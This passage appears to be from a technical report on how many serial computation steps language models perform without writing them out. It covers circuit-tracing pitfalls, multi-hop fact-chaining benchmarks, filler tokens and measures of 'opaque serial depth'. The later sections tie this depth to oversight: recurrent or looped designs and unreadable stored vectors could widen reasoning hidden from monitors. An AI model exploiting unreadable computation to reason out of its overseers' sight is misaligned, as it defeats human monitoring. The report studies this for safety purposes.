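
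These methods are still new. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) proposes another and describes the field as lacking tools to explain why a model attends to a particular token. Until such tools are standard, a short path in an attribution graph is weak evidence of a shallow circuit when the task involves finding something in the text.

### Comparisons that leave a step unchanged

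Activation patching misses any component whose output is the same in both prompts, such as head 0.2 in the docstring circuit. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, a November 2025 paper from OpenAI, describes a similar case, in which the model has to track whether a variable in a Python program is a set or a string. The two prompts in each pair give the variable different types but the same name, so patching between them misses the part of the circuit that copies the name. A researcher would see the type arrive at the end of the prompt but miss the step that determined which variable to look up.

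The OpenAI researchers instead replace activations with their average over the training data. This removes the variable's name as well as its type, so the test detects the copying step. Another check uses several comparison prompts, each changing one thing the task depends on. If changing the name reveals a component that changing the type did not, the circuit needs the components found by both changes.

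A comparison that changes too much of the prompt can make a circuit look deeper than it is. It also picks up general steps, such as recognising that the text is a program, which can lengthen the path but aren't specific to the task. Whether to count these steps is partly a matter of definition, but two circuits are comparable only if the researchers made the same choice for both.

### Weak links and missing inputs

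Most methods discard connections below some threshold. In the worked example with an embedding E and components X and Y, Y supplied 0.2 of the output's input. Dropping every share below 0.25 would remove this connection and shorten the longest path from two components to one. A long chain has more connections that could fall below the threshold, so pruning tends to make circuits look shallower, while keeping every weak connection tends to make them look deeper.

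Ameisen and colleagues compared several pruning thresholds on the graph for one prompt. The default left 55 nodes, and features in the graph accounted for 70% of the input to the important nodes. A looser threshold left 236 nodes and raised that figure to 87%. A depth count is more convincing if it stays the same over a range of thresholds.

Error nodes also bias mean path length downwards. The mean includes only paths that start from the prompt's tokens, and every feature along a path may get some of its input from errors. If errors supply a fifth of each feature's input, a path through one feature keeps 80% of its weight, while a path through five keeps 33%. In one comparison by Ameisen and colleagues, features carried 61% of the total influence from the tokens to the output with a cross-layer transcoder, and 37% with per-layer ones. The per-layer figure of 3.7 may therefore be too low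 by more than the cross-layer figure. The best transcoder that Zhuo and colleagues tested in November 2026 reached only about 62%.

A graph normally includes only active features, so it can also miss steps that work by switching a feature off. In Haiku, for example, features for familiar people suppress features for being unable to answer. Ameisen and colleagues found this step by comparing a prompt about Michael Jordan with one about the invented "Michael Batkin", and focusing on features that were active in at least one of the two.

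### Components that contain several steps

A circuit can look shallower than it is when several components in series are counted as one stage, as with the lookbacks in Llama-3-70B and the hand-made groups of features in attribution graphs. Researchers can check for this by splitting the stage by layer and cutting the links between the parts.

Heads are smaller units, but one head can still carry several signals. *Sparse Attention Decomposition* (2024) traced the signals that pass between heads in parts of GPT-2's IOI circuit and found considerable detail that earlier studies had missed, including detail about the redundant paths. Redundant paths mainly add width, and so does dividing the computation into very fine features. Ameisen and colleagues examined twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature for this word that was active on all of them.

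Merging components that seem to do the same job could remove a real stage from the circuit. According to an article on the visualisation tool HeadVis in the Transformer Circuits Thread, a head can behave quite differently on varied text than on a narrow dataset. Two heads that look interchangeable on one set of prompts may therefore have different functions.

### Circuits with few enough connections to read

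Some of these errors are easier to avoid in a model with very few connections. OpenAI researchers trained transformers on Python code with most weights forced to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero, so each neuron reads from and writes to just a few places. For the same accuracy, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predict text equally well.

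The researchers worked out three circuits by hand. The table applies this report's measures to their descriptions.

| Task | Main steps | Layers spanned | Longest path | Functional stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close a string with the right quotation mark | An MLP in layer 0 identifies the opening mark, and a head in layer 10 copies its type | 11 | 2 | 2 |
| Close a flat or nested list | A head in layer 2 measures the depth of nesting, and a head in layer 4 checks whether it is high enough | 6 | 4 | 2 |
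| Track a variable's type | A head in layer 4 attaches the name to the value, and a head in layer 6 uses the name to find it | 3 | 2 | 2 |

Counting the layers a circuit spans can make it look deeper than it is. The string circuit spans 11 layers but has only two components in series. It has nine connections in total, so it is unlikely to contain a hidden step.

In the list circuit, a head in layer 3 mostly amplifies what the layer 2 head wrote. Deleting its output raised the model's prediction error by 0.004, but replacing that output with a scaled copy of the earlier signal raised the error by only 0.0007, so the later head adds little of its own. An MLP in layer 7 also mainly rescales the result. The longest path has four components if we count this head and the MLP, and two if we don't.

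The same circuit measures nesting by averaging over all earlier tokens, so a very long list should dilute the signal. As predicted, the complete model failed on long nested lists, and so did ordinary models of similar ability.

Direct reading may work for other parts of such models too. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that researchers can identify the meaning of many nonzero weights individually, which is much rarer in ordinary models. But weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more computing power than ordinary models of the same ability, so they have stayed small. Limiting each neuron to a few inputs could also make circuits deeper, since a neuron may then depend on an earlier neuron that it would not need in an ordinary model.

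### Several circuits that fit equally well

Even in a sparse model, a small circuit that performs well may not be the one the model uses. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the OpenAI method on simple English sentences. In one task, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two names. Every sentence used to find the circuit had one male and one female name, so a circuit could succeed either by matching the first name or by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second.

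Drori ran the search 100 times from different random starting points, and 77 runs reached the required accuracy. Drori then tested these circuits on sentences with two names of the same gender. The full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81%, but many of the circuits gave it almost zero, so they must have relied on the second name. Testing on the original sentences could not reveal this, because circuits fit them whether or not they relied on the second name.

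Another of Drori's circuits had lost a step. In the full model, a head attends from the end of the sentence to a name. In the extracted circuit, the same head attends equally to every word, but the circuit still gets the right answer because the only values left in it respond strongly to names. A depth count based on this circuit would miss the components that direct the head's attention in the full model.

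The search found a circuit even for a nonsensical task, in which Drori required "is" after male names and "when" after female ones. That circuit had about 30 nodes and was over 95% accurate, while the real pronoun task needed about 10 nodes. Searching through many combinations of components can therefore assemble a mechanism that the model never uses.

These results are evidence against the search method, but they don't show that weight-sparse training fails. Drori also set removed activations to zero, whereas OpenAI set them to their averages. Zeroing gives smaller circuits and may have made the problem worse. Drori suggests that attribution graphs are probably less vulnerable because researchers don't prune them to maximise performance on a task. A commenter recommended removing random or deliberately unfavourable subsets of the unused components instead of all of them at once, so that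 a circuit can't depend on one convenient combination of deletions. A simpler check is to repeat the search from different starting points. If the resulting circuits differ in depth, the step count depends on the search as well as the model.

### Which tasks researchers choose

Careful counts can still mislead us about language models if the tasks are unrepresentative. The 20 tasks in the OpenAI paper are all choices between two next tokens. The researchers picked the three circuits in the table because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each. The agreement on two functional stages is therefore weak evidence about how deep circuits usually are.

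The other well-known circuits have similar limits. Most produce one short answer that researchers can compare with a wrong one, from prompts that are easy to vary. These properties make patching possible, but they also favour tasks with a few clear steps. The docstring task is a partial exception. Heimersheim and Janiak chose it because it seemed to need depth. Researchers also can't trace a successful circuit for a task that needs more serial steps than the model can manage in one forward pass, because the model fails at the task.

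Drawing prompts at random from ordinary text would help, but researchers usually filter those prompts too. Zhuo and colleagues kept only prompts that the model completed correctly with a fairly rare word, and excluded those where the answer had already appeared in the text. The last rule avoids trivial copying, but it would also exclude IOI, docstring completion and most binding tasks, where the answer is always in the prompt and the difficulty is finding it.

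## How many facts a model can chain without writing a step down

To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model can recall that John Lennon performed the song and then that Yoko Ono was his wife. The second lookup needs the name from the first, so a model that answers without writing "John Lennon" must do both in series within one forward pass. Each lookup is called a hop, and the intermediate answer that links two hops is called the bridge. Haiku's chain from Dallas to Texas to Austin also has two hops.

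Questions like this don't test serial depth directly, because a model can reach the answer in other ways. Many texts about "Imagine" also mention Yoko Ono, so a model may have memorised that pair and not need the bridge. It may also guess a popular answer.

### Ruling out shortcuts

*Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with a question about which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The bridge is her birth year, 1984, and the answer is the United States. Since Johansson is American, a model that associates her with the United States gets this right without knowing when she was born.

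SOCRATES is a set of 7,232 questions designed to avoid such cases. It includes only questions whose first and last items never appear together in any of about 4.8 billion documents searched. For each model, the test also excludes any question the model still gets right when the name is removed, as in "In the year the person was born". The score counts only questions for which the model knows both single facts.

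GPT-4o answered 7.6% of these questions correctly when answering directly and 92.8% when it could write out the steps. When answering directly, it got 84.5% of the questions with a country as the bridge right, but only 5.7% of those with a year. About 96% of the questions have a year as the bridge, so the overall score mostly reflects these. The country score is based on at most 166 questions. Yang and colleagues suspect that models do better with countries because facts about a country appear together more often in the training data.

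The precautions matter a great deal. On a similar set of questions without them, models scored about three times as high.

### Finding the two hops in the layers

Early evidence from models' activations was stronger for the first hop than for the second. *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues, 2024) tested three LLaMA-2 models on prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". It used the logit lens to check whether the activations pointed more strongly to Stevie Wonder on this prompt than on one about "Thriller", which has a different singer. Prompts like the "Superstition" one did so in about 70% of cases, compared with 50% by chance.

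To test the second hop, the researchers artificially strengthened the model's signal for Stevie Wonder. In about 60% of cases, this moved the model's predictions closer to those it makes for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". Both effects occurred together in about 40% of cases. That is more than the 25% expected if each effect were as likely to occur as not, but close to the 42% expected if the effects were unrelated and occurred at their observed rates. A prompt that triggered the first hop was therefore apparently no more likely than others to show the second. The first hop also became more reliable in larger models, while the second did not. The results varied widely by question type, however, and for up to 23% of the types both effects appeared in more than 80% of cases.

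Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, looked for the layers in which each hop happens. They used Patchscopes, which copies an activation into a second prompt that gets the model to describe what the activation represents. This reveals the layer by which the model has identified Lennon at the word "Imagine", and the layer by which it has found Ono at the last word of the original prompt. To limit shortcuts, they removed questions that a model could answer without the song's title or without the word "performer".

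The table gives the average layer at which each item first became readable in questions the models answered correctly. The last column covers questions they got wrong.

| Model | Layers | Bridge readable from | Answer readable from | Failures fixed by back-patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 16.2 | 41–42% |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 16.9 | 32–36% |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 13.5 | 39–47% |
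| LLaMA 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 30.7 | 57–58% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 14.1 | 56–66% |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 13.5 | 62–63% |

The bridge appears before the answer in every model, as we would expect from a serial chain. The gap between the two columns doesn't measure how long the second hop takes, because the method could read the bridge in only 46% to 75% of these questions and the two averages cover different cases.

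This order suggests that models may fail because the first hop finishes late and the remaining layers don't contain the second fact. Biran and colleagues tested this on questions where the model could produce each fact separately but couldn't combine them. They took an activation from a later layer, put it back into an earlier layer at the same word, and let the run continue. This procedure, called back-patching, gives the model a second pass through some of its layers. It fixed 32% to 66% of the failures, depending on the model and the word.

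A failure counted as fixed if any pair of layers gave the right answer, and a 32-layer model has almost 500 pairs, so some of the successes could be luck. Still, the result is consistent with a model that has the necessary facts but retrieves the second one too late. GPT-2 Medium may fail at the Colored Objects task for a similar reason, since its inhibition heads seem to run before the information they need is ready.

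### Combining facts that a model learned separately

Invented facts are a cleaner test because no existing text can contain the answer. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) fine-tuned four models, including GPT-4o, on facts such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", each in a separate document. The training also included worked two-hop questions about other characters, so the models could learn the task. The models learned the single facts and could usually combine them when they wrote out the steps. But when they had to say immediately where Russ's spouse was born, they did no better than chance.

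The order in which a model stores the facts can't be the whole explanation. If the first fact is in layer 20 and the second is in layer 10, the model does find the bridge too late to look up the second fact. But if models stored facts in random layers, the order would be right about half the time, and accuracy should be near 50%. Balesni and colleagues also trained the first facts into the lower layers of Llama 3 8B and the second facts into higher ones, and the model still failed to chain them.

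The same model could combine an invented fact with a natural one. In one case, it learned that a fictional woman's favourite programming language is Scala, then had to name the creator of her favourite language. Across 17 sets of invented facts, Llama 3 8B got about 20% of such questions right, though it knew only about 65% of the natural facts involved. The link between the person and the language existed only in the fine-tuning data, so this is strong evidence that the model can take two hops in one forward pass.

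#### Why the second fact matters more

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, offer an explanation that would fit both results. They trained an 8-layer transformer from scratch on abstract facts. The training data included every fact on its own, but only some facts also appeared in two-hop questions. The model learned to identify the bridge by layer 5 and to take the second hop in later layers.

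The model could answer new two-hop questions if the second fact had been part of two-hop training, even when the first had not. The model always failed if the second fact had appeared only on its own. For a single fact, the lower layers do the lookup, and the upper layers only convert the result into an output. Zhang and colleagues found that a linear map could reproduce nearly all of what the upper layers did with single facts, but not what they did with two-hop questions. The upper layers therefore never learn to look up a fact that the model has seen only on its own.

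In the Scala example, the first fact is new, and the second probably appeared in many contexts during pretraining. In the example about Russ and Hay, both facts are new, and the model has seen them only separately.

To fix the failure, Zhang and colleagues made the top four layers share their weights with the bottom four, so that any lookup the model learns is available at both depths. The model then succeeded on every kind of two-hop question. Since the new model also ran eight layers, a lack of layers did not cause the original failure.

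Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, found the same pattern in ordinary sentences. They pretrained GPT-2 models on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy. For people who appeared only in plain biographies, a model could answer up to 97% of questions about one fact but only about 1% of questions that combined two, such as when someone's friend was born. Adding sentences that combine two facts raised accuracy on new two-fact questions to as much as 76%, but only for the people in those sentences. Three-hop accuracy stayed at chance, but this doesn't show a limit on depth because the added sentences never combined more than two facts.

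#### Four hops in twelve layers

Small models can learn longer chains if the training data contains enough of them. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, a model the size of GPT-2 small reached 100% accuracy on new four-hop questions about 500 people. It found each bridge in a higher layer than the previous one.

The number of layers required grew roughly in proportion to the number of hops, but the amount of training data required grew much faster. Three-hop questions needed about 10 times as many training examples as two-hop ones, and four-hop questions needed 100 times as many. This was mainly because longer chains allow more combinations of relations. With 20 relations such as "teacher" and "instructor", there are 400 ways to combine two and 160,000 ways to combine four. When the researchers allowed only one relation in each of the first two positions, the model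 learned four-hop questions with the amount of data that had been enough for two-hop ones.

### Results for newer models

Large models released in 2025 are much better than earlier ones at chaining natural facts. One test question, for example, is about the state flower of the Nth US state to join the union, where N is the age at which Pushkin died. Gemini 3 Pro can answer it without writing anything down first. The question takes three hops: Pushkin died at 37, the 37th state was Nebraska, and Nebraska's flower is goldenrod.

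The table shows accuracy with the question alone and with filler, which here means the numbers from 1 to 300 written after the question.

| Model | Two hops | Two hops with filler | Three hops | Three hops with filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |

The older GPT-4 scored 9.7% on two hops and 3.9% on three. All the models were at or near chance on four hops. Models newer than these may do better.

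Several controls make shortcuts unlikely. The questions combine largely unrelated facts, so few texts would mention the first and last items together. Each type of question has many possible answers, and always giving the most common one would score below 5%. The test also avoids phrases such as "the 17th US president", which a model may treat as another name for Andrew Johnson. Claude Opus 4.5 got 99.7% of the single facts right, and 96.8% of the full questions when it could reason in writing, so the questions are clear enough.

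The Gemini result is a little less certain because Gemini 3 Pro's written reasoning can't be turned off. The test counted any reply that came with reasoning as wrong, but there is a small chance that some reasoning went unreported. The model's poor results on four-hop questions are evidence against this, since written reasoning would have helped there too.

#### What filler adds

Filler, like any longer text, adds positions but no serial steps, so the improvement must come from more computation in parallel. Repeating the question several times helps about as much as filler.

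Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, examined how two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, use filler positions. In one task, the model solves a system of equations in which each value depends on the one before. Without filler, DeepSeek V3 works out the values at the answer position, with earlier values in lower layers and later values in higher ones. With 25 dots after the question, earlier values still appear in lower layers than later ones, but the values appear at different dots.

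The dots also influence the answer. When Brauer and colleagues replaced the stored activations at the dots with those from another question, the other question's answer typically rose from 236th to 15th place in the model's predictions. The model gave that answer in only 6% of cases, so the dots don't determine the answer alone. Spreading the work out may let a model finish an early step soon enough for a later one to use it, but these experiments don't show that this is why accuracy improves.

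#### Adding facts is easier than chaining them

Models do better when they can look facts up in parallel. With filler, Gemini 3 Pro got 89% of questions right when it had to recall two numbers and add them, such as an element's atomic number and the age at which someone died. Its accuracy fell to 36% when the question asked for the element whose atomic number equals such a sum. With each question repeated five times, Opus 4.5 got 86% right on the first kind of question and 7% on the second.

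The second kind of question needs one more lookup, which can't start until the model has computed the sum. The two sets of questions didn't use exactly the same facts, which may account for some of the drop. But the drop is so large that the extra serial step is probably the main cause.

### From hops to layers

Answering a three-hop question correctly takes at least three dependent lookups if no shortcut is available. When Gemini 3 Pro answers such questions correctly, its circuits therefore have at least three functional stages. We can't tell from its accuracy how many layers each stage takes.

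A model's failure to chain a given number of facts is even weaker evidence about the maximum. The model may have enough layers for another hop but not store the needed fact in a layer where it can use it, or it may never have learned to combine those facts.

The layers at which items become readable don't establish the order of the hops either. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied Patchscopes to questions with up to four hops. On four-hop questions that Llama 3 8B answered correctly, the final answer was readable at the last word from layer 4.2 on average. The first bridge became readable later, from layer 5.6, at the name the question starts from. They found no such reversal with two hops.

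Liu and colleagues suggest that the wording of a question makes some answers likely before the model has worked through the chain, much like an intuition. Disturbing the early activations at the end of the question had a strong effect in the weaker GPT-J, but much less in Llama 3 8B. The early answer may therefore be a guess that plays only a small part in the stronger model's prediction. The questions may also allow shortcuts, because the researchers checked that the models knew the single facts but not whether they had memorised the combination. The order in which the bridge and the answer become readable doesn't prove whether the model used the bridge or skipped the hops.

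### When the facts are in the prompt

The circuit is easier to trace when the model doesn't have to recall the facts from memory. Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*, trained a transformer with three layers and one attention head per layer. Each prompt contained five chains of the form "A leads to B, B leads to C" and ended with the first item of one chain. The trained model finds the last item in three steps:

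1. In layer 1, every item that follows another copies the one before it. "B" now holds a record of "A", and "C" holds a record of "B".
2. In layer 2, the final "A" looks for the item with a record of "A" and copies "B" from there.
3. In layer 3, the final position uses "B" to find the item with a record of "B", and copies "C".

Removing the MLPs made almost no difference, so the longest path has three heads. It has two functional stages if we count the first two heads as one lookup, as with the induction heads in IOI.

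The step-by-step method takes one layer per hop, plus one for the records, so $k$ hops need $k+1$ layers. Sixteen hops would need 17 layers, compared with six in the construction by Sanford and colleagues. For two hops, both need three layers. Guo and colleagues found that their model learned the step-by-step method.

Before it learned this method, the model went through a phase in which it picked the last item of a random chain. Llama-2-7B seems to do the same. It can follow a single chain, but adding a second, irrelevant chain cut the probability of the right answer by about half. After fine-tuning on 1,000 prompts with two chains each, it could also handle prompts with five chains. Llama-2-7B already had enough layers for the two lookups, but pretraining had left it with a shallower method.

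Opus 4.5 can chain more facts when they are in the prompt than when it has to recall them. When the prompt included a table for each hop and repeated the tables and the question, the model answered every two-hop and three-hop question correctly, and more than 75% of the four-hop ones. From memory, it was near chance on four hops, so the number of dependent lookups alone can't explain that failure. Finding a matching entry in a table may take only one or two heads, while recalling a fact may take several layers, which would leave room for fewer hops. The model may also have stored some of the facts only in layers that run before the chain needs them.

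## How much of a model's available depth is used

An 80-layer model can chain up to 160 components in a single forward pass, many more than the three lookups behind a three-hop answer. To judge how much of this depth models use, we also need to know how much the later layers build on the earlier ones.

### The ceiling on unwritten computation

Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure the ceiling as a model's opaque serial depth, the length of its longest computation between readable outputs. They count elementary operations rather than layers, because it isn't clear whether a normalisation step should count as a layer, or whether an attention layer should count the same as a single matrix multiplication. They describe the network as a circuit in the sense used in complexity theory, where each operation either combines two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, or applies a function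 to one number. The depth is the number of operations on the longest path from input to output. Many circuits can compute the same function, so the definition uses the shallowest one, but it excludes enormous circuits that amount to a lookup table of every possible input.

The paper illustrates the count with a small MLP that has one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output. Each hidden neuron ends with a ReLU.

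1. In the first hidden layer, each neuron multiplies the input by a weight and applies the ReLU. The four neurons work at the same time, so this layer takes 2 steps.
2. In the second hidden layer, each neuron multiplies its four inputs by weights (1 step), adds the four products (2 steps, because it can add them in pairs and then add the two sums) and applies the ReLU (1 step). This layer takes 4 steps.
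3. The output multiplies its four inputs by weights (1 step) and adds the products (2 steps), which takes 3 steps.

The depth is therefore at most 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. Adding $n$ numbers takes $\lceil\log_2 n\rceil$ steps, so doubling the number of neurons in a layer adds only one step to the sums that follow. Adding layers increases the depth much more.

Finding the shallowest circuit for a real model is probably infeasible, but any circuit that computes the same function gives an upper bound on the minimum depth. The table shows these bounds for Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, at the longest text each model can process.

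| Model | Layers | Longest possible chain of heads and MLPs | Upper bound on opaque serial depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 52 | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 68 | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 96 | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 124 | 11,662 |

We can't compare these bounds directly with the number of stages in a circuit, because each stage takes many operations. A typical layer of the 1B model accounts for 169 operations, and 68 of these come from four normalisation steps that mostly rescale a vector. On average, each head or MLP in the longest chain accounts for about 86 operations, so a circuit with four components in series uses several hundred of the 4,490 operations.

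The bound also grows slightly with the length of the text, because attention adds up contributions from more positions. For the 1B model, doubling the length adds 8 operations.

### Layer counts, loops and Astra

*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more specific version of the measure. The main change is to which outputs count as readable. Written tokens count if pretraining taught the model to produce them as human-understandable text and developers have not since added tokens that lack such meaning or made the model treat its tokens as another kind of data. Developers can therefore work out the depth before training a model. However, the measure can't detect when a model's written reasoning becomes garbled during ordinary training.

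They also allow each operation to be any function of two 32-bit numbers, so one operation can do the work of several. This lowers the bound for Gemma 3 1B from 4,490 to 1,954, although the model is the same. For a standard transformer with $L$ layers, vectors of $d$ numbers and a text of $S$ tokens, the depth is roughly

$$L\,(4\lceil\log_2 d\rceil+\lceil\log_2 S\rceil+17).$$

For a model with 80 layers, vectors of 8,192 numbers and a text of 131,072 tokens, the formula gives 80 × 86 = 6,880. Doubling the number of layers doubles the result, while doubling the vector length raises it by less than 5%. Among open models, the measure correlates strongly with the number of layers, as the formula implies.

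DeepSeek-V4-Pro is an exception because each of its 61 layers runs two long normalisation procedures, which add about 12,200 operations to the model's total. Each procedure works on only 16 numbers and uses nothing the model has learned, so it can't carry out any interesting reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues regard the resulting high score as a flaw in their measure.

Depth has grown slowly. In open models, it has risen roughly with the fourth root of the number of parameters active for each token. If this and other trends in training continue, depth will grow by about 22% a year. *Computational depth is all you need* (Vegesna and Dahal, 2026) puts frontier models at around 100 layers, close to the 96 that GPT-3 had in 2020.

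Recurrent designs could increase the available depth much faster. A looped, or recurrent-depth, transformer runs the same layers several times before it writes a token. Kahn reported in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?* (2026) that reports of Astra working this way had alarmed some AI safety experts. Sheffield and colleagues quote OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as replying that the depth of the computation in the company's frontier models, including Astra, "is within a factor of two of GPT-4".

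This statement excludes a very large jump in depth, but it doesn't rule out a loop, since running 60 layers twice gives about the same depth as running 120 layers once. Astra could also be two or three times as deep as the OpenAI models just before it, if those were somewhat shallower than GPT-4.

Running a whole model $k$ times multiplies its opaque serial depth by $k$. If a model reasons by feeding its final vector back in as the next input, without turning it into a token, a thousand such steps make the depth a thousand times that of one forward pass. Brown-Cohen and colleagues find that the number of layers and tokens no longer limits this depth if the model can also store unreadable vectors between conversations and build on them later.

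A loop would also let a model reuse the facts and heads in its early layers. Back-patching had a similar effect when it corrected many of the wrong answers that models had given to two-hop questions.

### Short paths in image networks

A network doesn't necessarily use all of its available depth. Early evidence came from residual networks for recognising images, which, like transformers, add each block's output to a shared stream. *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (Veit, Wilber and Belongie, 2016) studied one with 54 blocks and found that deleting almost any single block after training hardly changed its error. Deleting a layer from an older kind of network without a shared stream reduced that network to guessing.

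Most paths are of medium length, with more than 95% passing through 19 to 35 blocks. However, the gradient, which training uses to adjust the weights, shrinks as it passes back through more blocks, and nearly all of it came from the 0.45% of paths that are 5 to 17 blocks long. Veit and colleagues then trained a new network with only 23 randomly chosen blocks active at a time, so training never used the longest paths. Its error was 5.96%, compared with 6.10% after normal training, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

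*Multi-Residual Networks* (2016) tested the idea by replacing depth with width. A 14-layer network with ten parallel functions in each block had an error of 6.42% on the same set of images, compared with 6.37% for a 110-layer network with the same number of parameters.

Deleting a block mostly disrupts long paths. Removing one of 54 blocks breaks 9% of the paths that pass through five blocks, but 74% of those that pass through 40. The small effect of a deletion is therefore evidence that the network doesn't rely much on its longest paths. The gradient results are weaker evidence, because they show which paths drive training, not which ones the trained network needs. Recognising an image may also take fewer dependent steps than following a chain of facts, so these results don't establish whether language models rely on their longest paths.

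### Four experiments on language models

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, asked whether deeper language models perform more steps in sequence or spread the same steps over more layers. They worked mainly with Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, and ran most tests on ten grade-school maths problems from the GSM8K dataset. They repeated much of this work on other Llama 3.1 models and on Qwen 3 models with 8 to 32 billion parameters.

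The first measurement was the ratio of each layer's output size to the size of the residual stream. This ratio dropped sharply around the middle of the model and rose again only in the last few layers. The direction of the outputs also changed around the middle, from mostly erasing information in the stream to mostly strengthening what was already there. The ratio would tend to fall even if late layers did just as much work, because the stream grows as layers add to it and an output of the same size becomes a smaller share. The drop was less clear in Qwen 3, and the 32-billion-parameter version used all its layers, with the late ones contributing more than the early ones.

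The researchers next skipped one layer at a time and measured how much this changed the output of every later layer. Skipping a layer in the second half of the model changed later layers much less than skipping one in the first half, but it still had a large effect on the next-token prediction. The late layers therefore contribute to the prediction mostly without using one another's results. Skipping a second-half layer only at earlier tokens had little effect on the tokens that followed. The logit lens also showed the predictions starting to approach their final form around the middle of the model.

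The third experiment tested whether harder problems use more depth. Csordás and colleagues took questions with different numbers of hops from a dataset called MQuAKE, and problems of different difficulty from the MATH dataset, with 20 examples at each level. They calculated a depth score,

$$d=\frac{\sum_l l\,e_l}{\sum_l e_l},$$

where $e_l$ is the effect of skipping layer $l$ on later tokens. The score rises if a model relies more on its later layers. It did not rise with the number of hops or the difficulty of the problem. In a separate test on an arithmetic problem, they erased the activations at one token at a time. All the tokens remained important until about the middle of the model, although the later steps of the calculation should depend on the results of the earlier ones.

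Finally, they compared two Qwen 2.5 models, one with 28 layers and one with 48. They trained a linear map from every layer of the smaller model to every layer of the larger one to predict the larger model's activations. If the larger model used its extra layers for new kinds of computation, the smaller model's activations should predict those layers poorly. Instead, layers at the same relative depth matched best, so the middle of one model corresponded to the middle of the other. This suggests that the larger model spreads much the same computation over more layers. However, they tested only one pair of models, and a linear map can predict most of a vector while missing a small part that matters.

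Extra layers still seem to help. Among 132 base models, Csordás and colleagues found that deeper ones scored higher on benchmarks even after controlling for width. Vegesna and Dahal report that their language models kept improving up to 128 layers at a fixed width. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) describes one way depth could help without longer chains of reasoning. If each layer makes a small correction along a smooth path, more layers allow finer corrections, which reduces the error.

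### The share of layers depends on the measure

Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, tried to measure what share of a model's layers do more than refine a prediction. They located the start of refinement in three ways. The first places it where layers switch from erasing information to strengthening it. The other two use the logit lens to compare each layer's prediction with the final one. One places the start where the difference falls below half its maximum, and the other where more than 30% of the top five tokens match. The table shows the share of layers up to that point for Qwen 2.5 models on GSM8K.

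| Model | Layers | Switch to strengthening | Difference below half | Top tokens match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 28 | 75% | 82% | 86% |
| 7B | 28 | 75% | 93% | 96% |
| 14B | 48 | 69% | 88% | 96% |
| 32B | 64 | 73% | 92% | 95% |

The first measure gives a similar share for every model size, which agrees with the stretched-out pattern that Csordás and colleagues found. But for the 32B model, the share is 73% or 95%, depending on the definition. An estimate that half or a quarter of the layers do nothing new therefore depends partly on the chosen measure.

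Hu and colleagues also found no increase in the depth used by versions trained to reason at length, which suggests that these models improve by writing more steps rather than by doing more in each forward pass. Models also did not consistently use more depth for competition maths than for everyday language questions. However, the measures can be unstable. For one small reasoning model, the second measure gave 7% on GSM8K but 75% and 89% on the other two tasks.

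### A small core and a long refinement

Counting the connections a model needs is another way to measure how much of it matters. In *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) studied ten models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on about 5,000 short Wikipedia passages. They represented each forward pass as a graph, with a separate connection for every pair of tokens that a head links. The graph has about five million connections for a 100-token text and a model with 32 layers and 32 heads per layer.

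Their method starts from the final prediction and works backwards, at each step adding the available connection that carries the largest share of its target's input. They tested the set of chosen connections at 26 different sizes, each time setting all other connections to zero and comparing the resulting prediction with the full model's.

The prediction improves quickly as the graph grows from 0.01% to 1% of the full size. About 0.1% is enough to recover the most likely token, and 1% recovers 40% to 60% of the total probability. Beyond 1%, each added connection contributes little, so matching the rest of the distribution takes a much larger graph. In one 14-billion-parameter model, about 80% of the connections in the 0.1% graph were in the earlier layers. Later layers and attention heads made up a larger share once the graph grew past 1%.

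This core is a small part of the model, but it can still be deep. In the example above, 0.1% is about 5,000 connections, which could include a chain through every layer. Kervadec and colleagues measured how many connections are needed for the prediction and which layers they are in, but not the longest necessary path. The method also ranks connections by size, so it may include large ones that aren't needed and omit small ones that are. Setting the other connections to zero can also put the model in states that never occur in normal use.

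The computation required a larger graph when the model's prediction of the next token was less certain and when that token was a rarer word. But the correlation with uncertainty averaged only 0.22, and a larger graph may be wider without being deeper.

### Do these averages imply shallow circuits?

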